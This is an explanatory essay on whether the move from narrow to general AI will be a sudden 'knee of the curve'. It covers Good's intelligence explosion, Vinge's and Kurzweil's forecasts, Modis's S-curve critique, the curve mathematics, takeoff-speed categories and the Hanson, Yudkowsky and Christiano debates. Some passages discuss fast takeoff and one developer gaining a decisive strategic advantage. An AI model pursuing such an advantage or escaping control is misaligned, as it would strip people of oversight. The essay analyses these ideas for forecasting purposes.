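# Is the shift from narrow to general AI a sudden "knee of the curve"? The arguments and the evidence

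## What is the "knee of the curve", and how did it become a claim about AI?

The "knee of the curve" is the point at which a growth curve appears to turn from nearly flat to steep. Forecasters who apply the phrase to artificial intelligence predict that progress will look slow for a long time and then turn sharply upward somewhere around the level of human ability. They expect programs that do one thing well to be followed by machines that do nearly everything people do, and soon much more.

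The prediction depends on a distinction between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks. For example, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 could not have played checkers. General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person.

Two people who both expect a sharp turn "at AGI" may have different events in mind, because definitions of AGI vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. People who survey AI researchers tend to ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, or about the full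 automation of labor, which also requires someone to put the machines to work. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, and the median for full automation was 2116, 69 years later.

### The shapes in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about the shape of a graph that plots some measure of ability over time. Linear growth, a straight line, adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time stays constant. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way. In superexponential growth the doubling time shrinks, so a quantity might take three years to double, then two, then one. An S-curve starts out exponential, slows after an inflection point and levels off, as sales of a new appliance do once most households own one.

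A jump, or discontinuity, is a single step that puts a measure many years ahead of its past trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures the size of these jumps in years of past progress. If a measure has been rising by one point a year and a single new device raises it by ten points, that is a ten-year discontinuity.

### From Good to Kurzweil

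The British statistician Irving John Good supplied the mechanism behind the argument. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers often date it to 1965) opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good meant a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

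Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument does not depend on the date. It covers what happens once such a machine exists, so it holds whether the machine follows a century of small improvements or appears suddenly.

In *Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because enthusiasts had been predicting AI within thirty years for the previous thirty, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" to follow. He called the event the Singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann had reportedly used the word in the 1950s about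 accelerating technology, but Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

Vinge also described how the arrival would happen, which Good's argument does not. The event that triggered it would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been tweaking some parameters. Yet he expected symptoms to build up over the years before it, such as automation moving into higher- and higher-level jobs. If it never happened, he expected hardware performance to begin leveling off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. The world would have some very powerful computers but no way to push them further, and the curve would turn out to be an S.

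In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that people misjudge growth because they extrapolate the pace they have recently lived through, and any short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. He illustrated this with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and so on, doubling each time. By the end of the first half of the board, the emperor owes about four billion grains, the yield of one large field. In the second half he goes bankrupt or, in another version, has the inventor beheaded. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings of computer performance since the Second World War, which put 2001 almost exactly at the middle of the 64-square board.

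Kurzweil gave the phrase its best-known statement four years later, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the knee of the curve as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable", shortly after which the trend becomes explosive. He believed that both the rate of fundamental technical change and the capacity of information technology were beginning to reach this stage. He predicted that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, which he took as the sign of intelligence indistinguishable from a human's. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year when an AI will be able to do everything a human being can, and 2045 as the year of the Singularity. The writer Kevin Kelly replied, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, that the turn in an exponential curve always seems to be about now.

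### Three claims under one phrase

Kurzweil defines the knee as the point where people notice the growth. People who talk of a knee in AI progress often mean something stronger, so it helps to name the different claims separately: late notice, a rising rate, and a jump.

The modest claim is that growth proceeds at a constant percentage throughout, and people overlook it until the absolute amounts become large. In Kurzweil's example, the Internet quadrupled from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later, the same fourfold growth in two years, from 20 million to 80 million nodes, was obvious to everyone. In his parable of the lily pads, a lake owner goes on vacation while the pads cover less than one percent of the water, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. On this reading, nothing about the growth changes at the knee, and human-level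 ability has no special role, except perhaps that people start paying attention when a machine does *their* job. Kasparov scorned the state of computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later, which Kurzweil explained by the continued doubling of computer power every year.

A rising rate means that the doubling time itself gets shorter as AI approaches human level, most plausibly because AI begins to do the research that improves AI. Kurzweil believed in both a rising rate and late notice, and he thought the rate had started rising long before there was any significant AI. By his count, the speed of computers per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He called this "double" exponential growth and attributed it to people spending more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.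 He also expected a feedback loop like Good's, in which machines would improve their own designs faster and faster once they could design technology as people do.

"Sudden" most naturally suggests a jump, in which systems remain weak or specialized until a single step produces a general one. This is the most dramatic claim about the shift from narrow to general AI, and Vinge's startled researchers are an example of it. Kurzweil denied that there would be such a jump, so it is a mistake to cite him for one. He wrote that from a mathematical perspective "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", only growth so steep that it will look like a break to people whose own minds have not been enhanced. He described narrow applications of computer intelligence as gradually broadening, in one type of activity after another. He also saw the smooth curve as a composite. In a reply to the computer scientist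 Jaron Lanier, published as Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he described a "cascade of S-curves", each belonging to one technological paradigm. When vacuum tubes run out of room for improvement, transistors take over and the overall trend continues.

Evidence for one of these claims can be evidence against another. Suppose a measure of AI ability has doubled every year for a decade. Late notice requires this kind of steady growth, but it also means that the growth rate did not rise and no jump occurred during that decade, though either could still happen next year.

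### A jump to general AI, or an explosion after it

Researchers who study the risks of AI had a similar confusion over their term "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. When somebody predicted a "hard takeoff", it was often unclear which part was supposed to be hard. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, split the idea in two. The first part is sudden emergence, a discontinuity *to* AGI. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* defines it as the hypothesis that AI development will run through mostly inconsequential systems and then leap to extremely capable ones. The second part is an explosive aftermath, a discontinuity *from* AGI. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* defines it as AI improving extremely rapidly to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists.

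One can accept either sudden emergence or an explosive aftermath without accepting the other. Good's argument, if it works, implies an explosive aftermath but leaves open whether AGI would emerge suddenly. A laboratory might also suddenly develop a general system and then find it very hard to improve. The jump that people associate with the knee is the same as sudden emergence. A rising rate of progress overlaps with the explosive aftermath but could begin before AGI, because systems that can do a tenth of a researcher's work may already speed up research a little. Late notice has no counterpart in Garfinkel's scheme because it involves no discontinuity.

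In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. He also marked points along the way, starting with human level. Next comes the "crossover", where the AI itself provides most of the input to further improvement, then the point where one system is as capable as all of human civilization, and then strong superintelligence.

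Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when AI reaches human level. His three categories therefore describe only what happens afterward, and a fast takeoff in his sense could follow fifty years of steady, well-publicized progress. His labels can also mislead, because a "moderate" takeoff could begin and end between two elections, a pace few people would call moderate. Some later writers also use "slow takeoff" for any rise without jumps, even one that takes only a few years.

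### Speed, abruptness and date

Abruptness is whether general AI arrives as a break with the previous trend. Speed is how long AI takes to climb from human level to far beyond it. The date is when general AI arrives. None of the three determines either of the others, as the invented histories below show. A "short" climb here takes a year or less, and a "long" one takes decades.

| Arrival | Climb | Date | What it could look like |
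|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Short | Early | In 2028 a laboratory changes one part of its training method. The next model can do any office job, and a month later it far outperforms every expert. |
| Jump | Short | Late | Decades of disappointing systems end in 2090 with one insight. Superhuman machines follow within weeks. |
| Jump | Long | Early | A new method yields a human-level system at a stroke in 2029, but each further improvement needs new chip factories, and the climb lasts until 2060. |
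| Jump | Long | Late | The same stroke of luck comes in 2090, and the climb lasts into the 2120s. |
| Gradual | Short | Early | Ability doubles every month along an unbroken trend, reaches human level in early 2029 and leaves it far behind by Christmas. |
| Gradual | Short | Late | Doubling times shrink smoothly over half a century. Systems pass human level in the spring of 2080 and are far beyond it by the fall. |
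| Gradual | Long | Early | Each year's systems are slightly better than the last. They draw level with people in 2030 and pull far ahead only in the 2060s. |
| Gradual | Long | Late | The same slow climb reaches human level in 2090 and goes far beyond it around 2150. |

The three are logically independent, but real causes may still link them. If AI systems help with research before they reach human level, progress speeds up earlier, and general AI arrives sooner than it would if nothing changed until that threshold, other things being equal. So someone who expects general AI to arrive gradually may have good reason to expect it early, even though "gradual" suggests a late arrival.

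### What hangs on the answer

The most obvious thing at stake is warning, because a sudden takeoff gives little of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a debate between two AI-safety researchers, describes a slow takeoff as one that leaves time to test systems slightly below human level, see how they respond and bring governments on board. Nobody has to get everything right ahead of time. The drawback is the usual muddle, in which outcomes depend on competition among many companies and states and no one party controls them.

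Warning is of limited use, though, if events then move too fast for people to act on it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an intelligence explosion would force decisions on matters such as the rights of digital beings much faster than human institutions are designed to make them, leaving no time for long deliberation or trial and error. This worry applies even if the curve is perfectly smooth, as long as it is steep.

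The other stake is whether one developer could pull far ahead of everybody else. AI Impacts lists a decisive strategic advantage for one party among the outcomes that a discontinuity makes more likely, and says that such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. That seems too strong, because a steep enough curve can have a similar effect. If a company has a six-month lead and ability doubles once a year, its systems are about 40 percent ahead of its rivals' on whatever is being measured. If ability doubles every month, the same lead puts them ahead by a factor of 64, with no break in the trend. Whether that amounts to a decisive advantage depends on what is being measured and on whether the company can keep its methods secret for half a year.

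The three readings of the knee also call for different kinds of monitoring. If the knee is only late notice, the warning is already in the data, and observers only have to plot it properly and believe it. If the growth rate is rising, doubling times will start to shorten, which observers could catch by measuring often enough. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and they want monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. If the knee is a true jump, however, such monitoring could detect it only after it had happened, and any earlier warning would have to come from understanding why a jump was coming.

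## Does an exponential curve have a knee at all?

An exponential curve has no knee, because it grows by the same percentage in every period. The place where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the graph.

An exponential curve has the form y = A·e^(rt), where t is time in years, A is the value at time zero and r is the growth rate. Over any period of s years, the value multiplies by e^(rs), so sliding the curve sideways has the same effect as stretching it vertically. A chart of the last twenty years therefore looks identical to a chart of the twenty years before those, if each vertical axis runs up to the final value. Both show a long flat stretch on the left and a steep climb at the right-hand edge. The physicist Theodore Modis demonstrated this in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's book, by drawing one exponential at four vertical scales. The knee could plausibly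 be placed at time 70 in the first drawing and at time 7 in the last.

### The bend moves with the units

Still, the curve does bend, and it must bend most sharply somewhere. Calculus can find the spot. Curvature, the rate at which a curve changes direction, is

κ = y″ / (1 + y′²)^(3/2).

For an exponential the slope is y′ = r·y. Call it s. The second derivative is then r·s, so κ = r·s / (1 + s²)^(3/2). Setting the derivative with respect to s equal to zero gives 1 + s² = 3s², so the bend is sharpest where the slope equals 1/√2, or about 0.71. That happens at the time

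t* = (1/r)·ln(1/(√2·r·A)).

The position of the sharpest bend depends on the units chosen for quantity and time, because a slope of 0.71 means 0.71 units per year. If the units of quantity become c times smaller, A becomes c times larger and t* moves earlier by ln(c)/r. For example, suppose a data archive holds one gigabyte at the start of 2010 and doubles every year, so that r = ln 2. Measured in gigabytes, its sharpest bend falls in January 2010. Megabytes are a thousand times smaller, and ln(1000)/ln(2) is 9.97, so in megabytes the bend falls in January 2000. In terabytes it falls at the very end of 2019. If the archive is measured in gigabytes but time is counted in months, the bend falls in the summer of 2013.

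The choice of axis matters just as much. The table gives the height of the same archive's curve on a chart 100 millimeters tall.

| Start of year | Gigabytes | Linear axis, chart ends in 2026 | Linear axis, chart ends in 2030 | Logarithmic axis, chart ends in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | 0.002 mm | 0.0001 mm | 0 mm |
| 2014 | 16 | 0.02 mm | 0.002 mm | 20 mm |
| 2018 | 256 | 0.4 mm | 0.02 mm | 40 mm |
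| 2022 | 4,096 | 6 mm | 0.4 mm | 60 mm |
| 2026 | 65,536 | 100 mm | 6 mm | 80 mm |
| 2030 | 1,048,576 | off the chart | 100 mm | 100 mm |

On the linear chart that ends in 2026, the curve looks almost flat until 2022 and then rises steeply. On the one that ends in 2030, the 2026 value is only 6 millimeters high, and the turn seems to come four years later. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplication, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

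In an essay at The Technium, Kevin Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn a chart like Kurzweil's in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that mathematically an exponential "looks the same everywhere". But he argued that growth becomes explosive once the curve is high enough to transform the world, as happened with the Internet.

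That is a reasonable position. A steadily rising river will flood a town at a definite time, when it passes the top of the levee, whatever units we use to measure its height. But that time depends on the levee as well as the river, so anyone who predicts a flood has to say how high the levee is. Human ability might be a similar threshold for AI. Crossing it could matter enormously even if the rate of growth didn't change.

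Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepts that the apparent knee is an illusion. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". If he is right, feeling that we are at a knee is not evidence that we are, because people at every other point on the curve would feel the same. This also applies to Altman's own announcement in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", which Riemer and Peter (2026) quote in *Sam Altman says we're ‘in the singularity’ with AI*.

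In the 2025 essay, Altman also predicts that the rate of progress will keep accelerating. He could mean that the amount added each year will rise, as it does on any exponential, or that the percentage added each year will rise, when on an exponential it stays constant. He seems to mean the percentage when he imagines AI doing a decade's research in a year. Growth like that could still follow a smooth curve, but the curve would no longer be an exponential.

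### Curves that do turn

The simplest kind of real knee occurs when an exponential's growth rate changes at a particular date. Suppose something doubles every two years until 2030 and every six months afterward. On a logarithmic axis, its growth appears as two straight lines that meet at a corner in 2030. Switching to units a thousand times smaller raises both lines by the same distance, so the corner stays in 2030.

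Computer chips have such corners, but at the best-documented ones growth slowed. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* tracks the area that the smallest transistor takes up. Density doubled every 2.2 years until 2002, then the pace eased slightly, and a new transistor design later kept the trend going for another decade or so. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* found larger changes in the number of transistors on Intel's processors. The count doubled roughly every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. People had been calling all of this one law, usually with a doubling time of 18 months. If the count had doubled that often from 1971 on, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than its actual 42 million.

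In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the rate changes all the time, because it depends on the size already reached:

dy/dt = k·y^(1+ε), with ε greater than zero.

The percentage growth rate is k·y^ε, so it rises as y rises. (With ε equal to zero, this is the ordinary exponential again.) Starting from a value y₀, the solution is

y(t) = (y₀^(−ε) − ε·k·t)^(−1/ε).

The bracket shrinks to zero, and y goes to infinity, at the finite time t = 1/(ε·k·y₀^ε). Each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. If ε is 1 and the first doubling takes four years, the next takes two, then one, then six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight years. If ε is 0.1, each doubling is only about 7 percent shorter than the last, and a four-year first doubling leads to infinity after about sixty years. With only a few noisy doublings to go on, it would be hard to tell this second curve from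 an exponential, which stays finite at every finite time.

Changing the units does not move the date at which a hyperbola goes to infinity, so that date is a real feature of the curve. But the curve has no corner before then, because its doubling times shrink from the start. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop holding before that date. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* traces Vinge's term "singularity" to this kind of mathematics, in which a growth rate goes to infinity. Kurzweil told Kelly that he did not use the term in that sense. His metaphor was the edge of a black hole, past which an outsider can hardly see.

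A curve that looks exponential can also turn out to be a hyperbola when it is plotted against time. For two papers in the early 2000s, Modis collected milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and Kurzweil built the opening charts of his 2005 book on them. The change that each milestone brought seemed to grow exponentially, but the horizontal axis counted milestones, not years. Each gap between milestones was roughly half as long as the one before, so even an endless series of them would fit into a finite time. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) extended the exponential and found that the next milestones would fall in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and infinite change would follow within a year.

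Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, later reported that none of the milestones due by 2018 had appeared. He took this as support for an S-curve, which puts the next one around 2033. The support is weak because Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone. He had also conceded in 2012 that milestones might seem to crowd toward the present because people recall recent events better than remote ones. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took the long-run pattern more seriously and found that very simple functions describe it well. But he too read the supposed singular point as an inflection, after which change slows down. Kurzweil had told Kelly in 2006 that charts with a logarithmic time axis, including his own, should not be extrapolated and showed only that there had been acceleration.

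### The ceiling nobody can see

The S-curve, which levels off, is the hardest of these shapes to rule out. Its usual formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what is still left to grow. Long before the midpoint the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to M·e^(−αt₀)·e^(αt), an exponential. M and t₀ now appear only in a single product. Early data can pin down that product but not its two parts, so a low ceiling soon and a high ceiling much later fit equally well.

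An S-curve and the exponential that matches its early growth diverge slowly. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher than the S-curve by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value. The gap is 1 percent when the S-curve is at 1 percent of its ceiling, 15 percent when it is at 13 percent, and 100 percent at the midpoint. Modis takes 15 percent as the gap that nobody could overlook. If the quantity doubles yearly in its early phase, the S-curve reaches its midpoint less than three years after the gap reaches 15 percent.

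Modis's own fits show how much the estimated ceiling of an S-curve can vary. In 2006 he fitted one to world population in the twentieth century and got a ceiling of 9 billion. In 2012 he fitted one to world population over the past two thousand years and got 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent.

Modis agreed that exponentials have no knee, but suggested using the word for the moment when a growth process begins to have a serious impact on society. *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011) puts that moment between 10 and 13 percent of the S-curve's ceiling, which would limit further growth to a factor of 7 to 10. Above 13 percent, the departure from an exponential would be obvious. Below 10 percent, he argued, the process is still fragile, like a seedling that a rabbit can eat.

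The arithmetic behind the upper limit is sound, but the seedling argument is weak. Whether a technology disrupts people's lives depends on what it can do, not on how much further it might improve. AI at one percent of its maximum capability could still do most office work. Modis's numbers also depend on which point he chooses as the knee. In 2006 he allowed less than hundredfold growth after the knee, and in 2012 at most fourteenfold.

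Kurzweil replied, in a response the publisher printed with Modis's chapter, that he had made the same point about S-curves himself. He said that progress should be measured across the whole series of S-curves, as he had told Lanier. His list for computing, published at Edge, was electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Modis answers that such a series is part of a larger S-curve. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and then there were none left to find. He also expects a lull between one wave and the next.

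Kurzweil accepts that there is a final ceiling. He derives it from the physics of computation and puts it trillions of times above the present level, about as far ahead as computing had already come. So the two men disagree about the height of the ceiling, which no one can determine from the early part of a curve. Physics sets an upper limit, but that does not show that anyone will be able, or willing to pay, to get near it.

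A stack of S-curves also produces no knee by itself. If a new technology arrives every twenty years and each improves on the last a thousandfold, the combined curve doubles about every two years, with some variation. Data from only the years around a change of technology might show a sharp turn, and that local turn would be real. But the long-run rate rises only if new technologies arrive more often or bring larger improvements.

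### Does the exponent itself grow?

Kurzweil believed that the long-run growth rate was rising, but Modis suspected that the rise was an artifact. He noted that the "double" exponential appears only when Kurzweil divides performance by price, and he objected that dividing one S-curve by another need not produce it. In the early, exponential phase, if performance grows by a steady percentage and price falls by a steady percentage, performance per dollar also grows by a steady percentage, only a larger one. Its growth rate can rise only if at least one of the other two rates changes.

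Modis also distrusted R², the correlation statistic that Kurzweil printed on his charts. A steep straight line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly, so a high R² does not show that a curve fits the data well. Using a stricter measure of misfit, Modis found that an S-curve described the output of the US economy three times better than Kurzweil's exponential did. Some advantage was inevitable, because an S-curve has one more adjustable number and includes the exponential as a limiting case. Kurzweil replied that economic output is not an information technology and has nothing to do with his thesis. He wrote that transistor counts were not a proper test either, an objection that also applies to Tuomi's three doubling times and Modis's fits. For Kurzweil, the basic measure was calculations per second per constant dollar, which he said was "speeding up, not slowing down".

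Tuomi's survey of price studies gives this some support, though he drew a skeptical conclusion from it. In one set of estimates, the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers fell by 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, by 34 percent a year until 1994 and by 41 percent a year until 1999. The time it took for the price to halve dropped from three and a half years to sixteen months. But another method put the decline from 1995 to 2000 at only about 17 percent a year, which would mean no acceleration. Whether the decline sped up therefore depends on how economists adjust prices for quality. Researchers can also choose how to date chips. Tuomi pointed out that a 16-kilobit memory chip could be dated to 1976, when it became available, or perhaps to 1983, when its sales peaked, and that moving points sideways makes it easy to produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

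Kurzweil's own theory does not settle the matter. In an appendix to his book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he assumes that the speed of computation V is proportional to the world's knowledge W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

V = c₁·W and dW/dt = c₂·V, so dW/dt = c₁·c₂·W.

That is a plain exponential with a constant rate. He calls the first assumption conservative, because innovations usually multiply speed instead of adding to it. If each unit of knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor, then V = c₁·e^(bW) and dV/dt = b·c₂·V², which is hyperbolic growth with ε equal to 1, and V becomes infinite at a finite date. Whether the model produces steady growth or a runaway therefore depends on one assumption about how much new knowledge increases speed, and that assumption can't be determined from charts of past prices.

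### What a forecaster has to show

Anyone who predicts a knee in AI progress must therefore name a quantity and predict a change in its percentage growth rate. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes the idea that economic growth will accelerate sharply once advances in computing and AI cross some boundary. This prediction can be tested against the growth figures that statisticians publish every quarter.

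A claim about growth should name its measure, because the choice of measure can change the shape of the curve. Switching from gigabytes to megabytes doesn't change the growth rate, but other changes of measure do. In chess ratings, for example, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises in a straight line while its odds against an opponent with a fixed rating grow exponentially. A test score that cannot exceed 100 percent will flatten at the top however fast the underlying ability is growing, which is one difficulty with fitting curves to AI benchmarks.

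The change also has to be large compared with the noise. If a quantity has doubled every year and begins to double every six months, it will be 41 percent above its old trend after half a year and 100 percent above it after a full year. If single measurements scatter around the trend by a factor of two, nobody could be confident of the change until at least a year after it happened.

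## Is general intelligence one discovery or the sum of many?

The main argument for a jump to general AI is that generality may depend on one insight or a very few. Whoever found the last of them could then turn a weak system into a strong one almost at once. If generality is instead the sum of thousands of skills and pieces of knowledge that people have to build separately, no single step is large enough to be a jump.

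AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument. People can discover a simple technology in a few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring a large gain. There are some reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple. Evolution produced it relatively quickly. Playing the board game Go may involve most of the mental moves needed for other intellectual work. And deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, may already be the algorithm.

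If deep learning is the algorithm, however, the great discovery has already been made, and the remaining task is to run it on enough hardware, which normally improves gradually. A discovery can cause a jump only if it has not yet been made, and the jump will be larger if plenty of computing power is already available. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of a sudden takeoff, argued that this power was already available. He compared a processor running at two billion cycles a second with a neuron firing about a hundred times a second at best. In his view, nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking, so getting AI right could produce "a huge, discontinuous jolt".

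AI Impacts finds the one-algorithm argument weak, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps have been rare. To make it persuasive, someone would have to show that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI's rapid rise from modest to vastly superhuman ability.

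Hanson opened with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools all help to improve one another. UberTool keeps its improvements to itself and repeats the cycle until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a skilled team that tried to do it. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse seen in public, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, Engelbart's team should have made much faster progress than everyone else. Instead, they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a trip forward in time to see modern software would have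 helped them much. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Hanson called the underlying variable "lumpy design". The more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, the more competitors' results will vary. He also thought that information leaks keep competitors close together, and that this was why farming and industry produced less lopsided victories than the origin of life, which left no trace of any rival form.

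Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors and added others, most importantly "recursivity", meaning how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. But this kind of feedback could speed up progress even if intelligence were made of many parts.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's different views of the mind were clearest in their disagreement about Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found Lenat's argument plausible that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that clever architecture was overrated. If so, AI developers can't skip the work of accumulating knowledge. Yudkowsky believed that a mind needs the machinery that generates knowledge, and that a collection of facts can't replace it. In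 *Hard Takeoff* he wrote that he would not fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

The forecasts followed from these views. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability", where "fast" meant weeks or hours. Hanson expected a gradual transition involving many people, like the Industrial Revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought the first such AIs would be uploaded human brains. He also expected AI to be able to use Cyc's database long before it could use ordinary human writing.

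### Small secrets in a crowded field

By 2021 Paul Christiano, who also works on AI safety, was the leading gradualist. His argument is about what happens when many people look for the same valuable thing, and it does not require the mind to have many parts.

In a September 2021 discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano described two regularities. Making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and where the returns are bigger, more people are usually working already. Together these imply that small ideas with huge effects are rare in big industries, because somebody will already have found the easy gains. Christiano applied this to the most extreme case in the main exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). If some system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he said, then years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, and that earlier system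 would have been the one to take off.

Yudkowsky replied that the world is full of "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that can be known but that few people know. He gave Bitcoin as an example, since nobody had released a cryptocurrency a year earlier with 95 percent of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions. Another example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Companies were spending billions on better software of all kinds, but no other team of about fifteen people with corporate hardware was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. A breakthrough can therefore come from a part of a field where almost nobody is working, even if the field as a whole is crowded.

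Christiano had answers to several of these cases. He argued that few people had competed with the Wright brothers because their airplane had to become much better before it was worth anything. He attributed AlphaGo to a large laboratory taking over a problem from individual programmers, and estimated that even then the program was only a few years ahead of the trend. He accepted that his rule could have exceptions, and said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if the world had spent only $100 billion on AI research in total and then suddenly spent $1 trillion in a single year.

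Investment in AI has grown enormously since then, which by Christiano's reasoning makes a surprise breakthrough on a small budget less likely. But most of the money has gone into large language models, so there may still be almost no one working on other approaches.

In the follow-up discussion, Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, started with a probability of about 5 percent for a sudden leap because other technologies had seldom made one. He would have raised it for something that worked on entirely new principles, as nuclear bombs did compared with gunpowder, but he saw no sign that general intelligence was so different from existing neural networks. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought the record of other technologies was almost irrelevant. He said that once you know you are in a bookstore, you should stop worrying that most stores don't sell books. He argued that general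 intelligence is a special case because it had already taken over the world once, in the form of human beings.

Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky's theory seemed to predict nothing unusual until the end. Christiano expected revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, to climb quickly to something below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. They did eventually find something to bet on, AI's performance in a mathematics olympiad.

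### What the human brain suggests

The argument from evolution starts with how recently humans and chimpanzees split, about seven million years ago. By Yudkowsky's figure, they still share 95 percent of their DNA. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that the two species' brains have the same main parts, including a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Humans have somewhat different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but no special "engineering" module. Only humans have traveled to the Moon, yet the main anatomical difference between the two brains is that the human one is three or four times larger.

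Humans evolved under selection for skills such as chipping handaxes and outwitting their neighbors. The same brains can also do the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed to build a nuclear plant, though evolution never selected for those abilities. Yudkowsky inferred in 2021 that so many abilities could not have arisen one by one through so few genetic changes, so they must share a common core that a small change of design is enough to reach. If evolution could produce such a core by accident, engineers might do so too.

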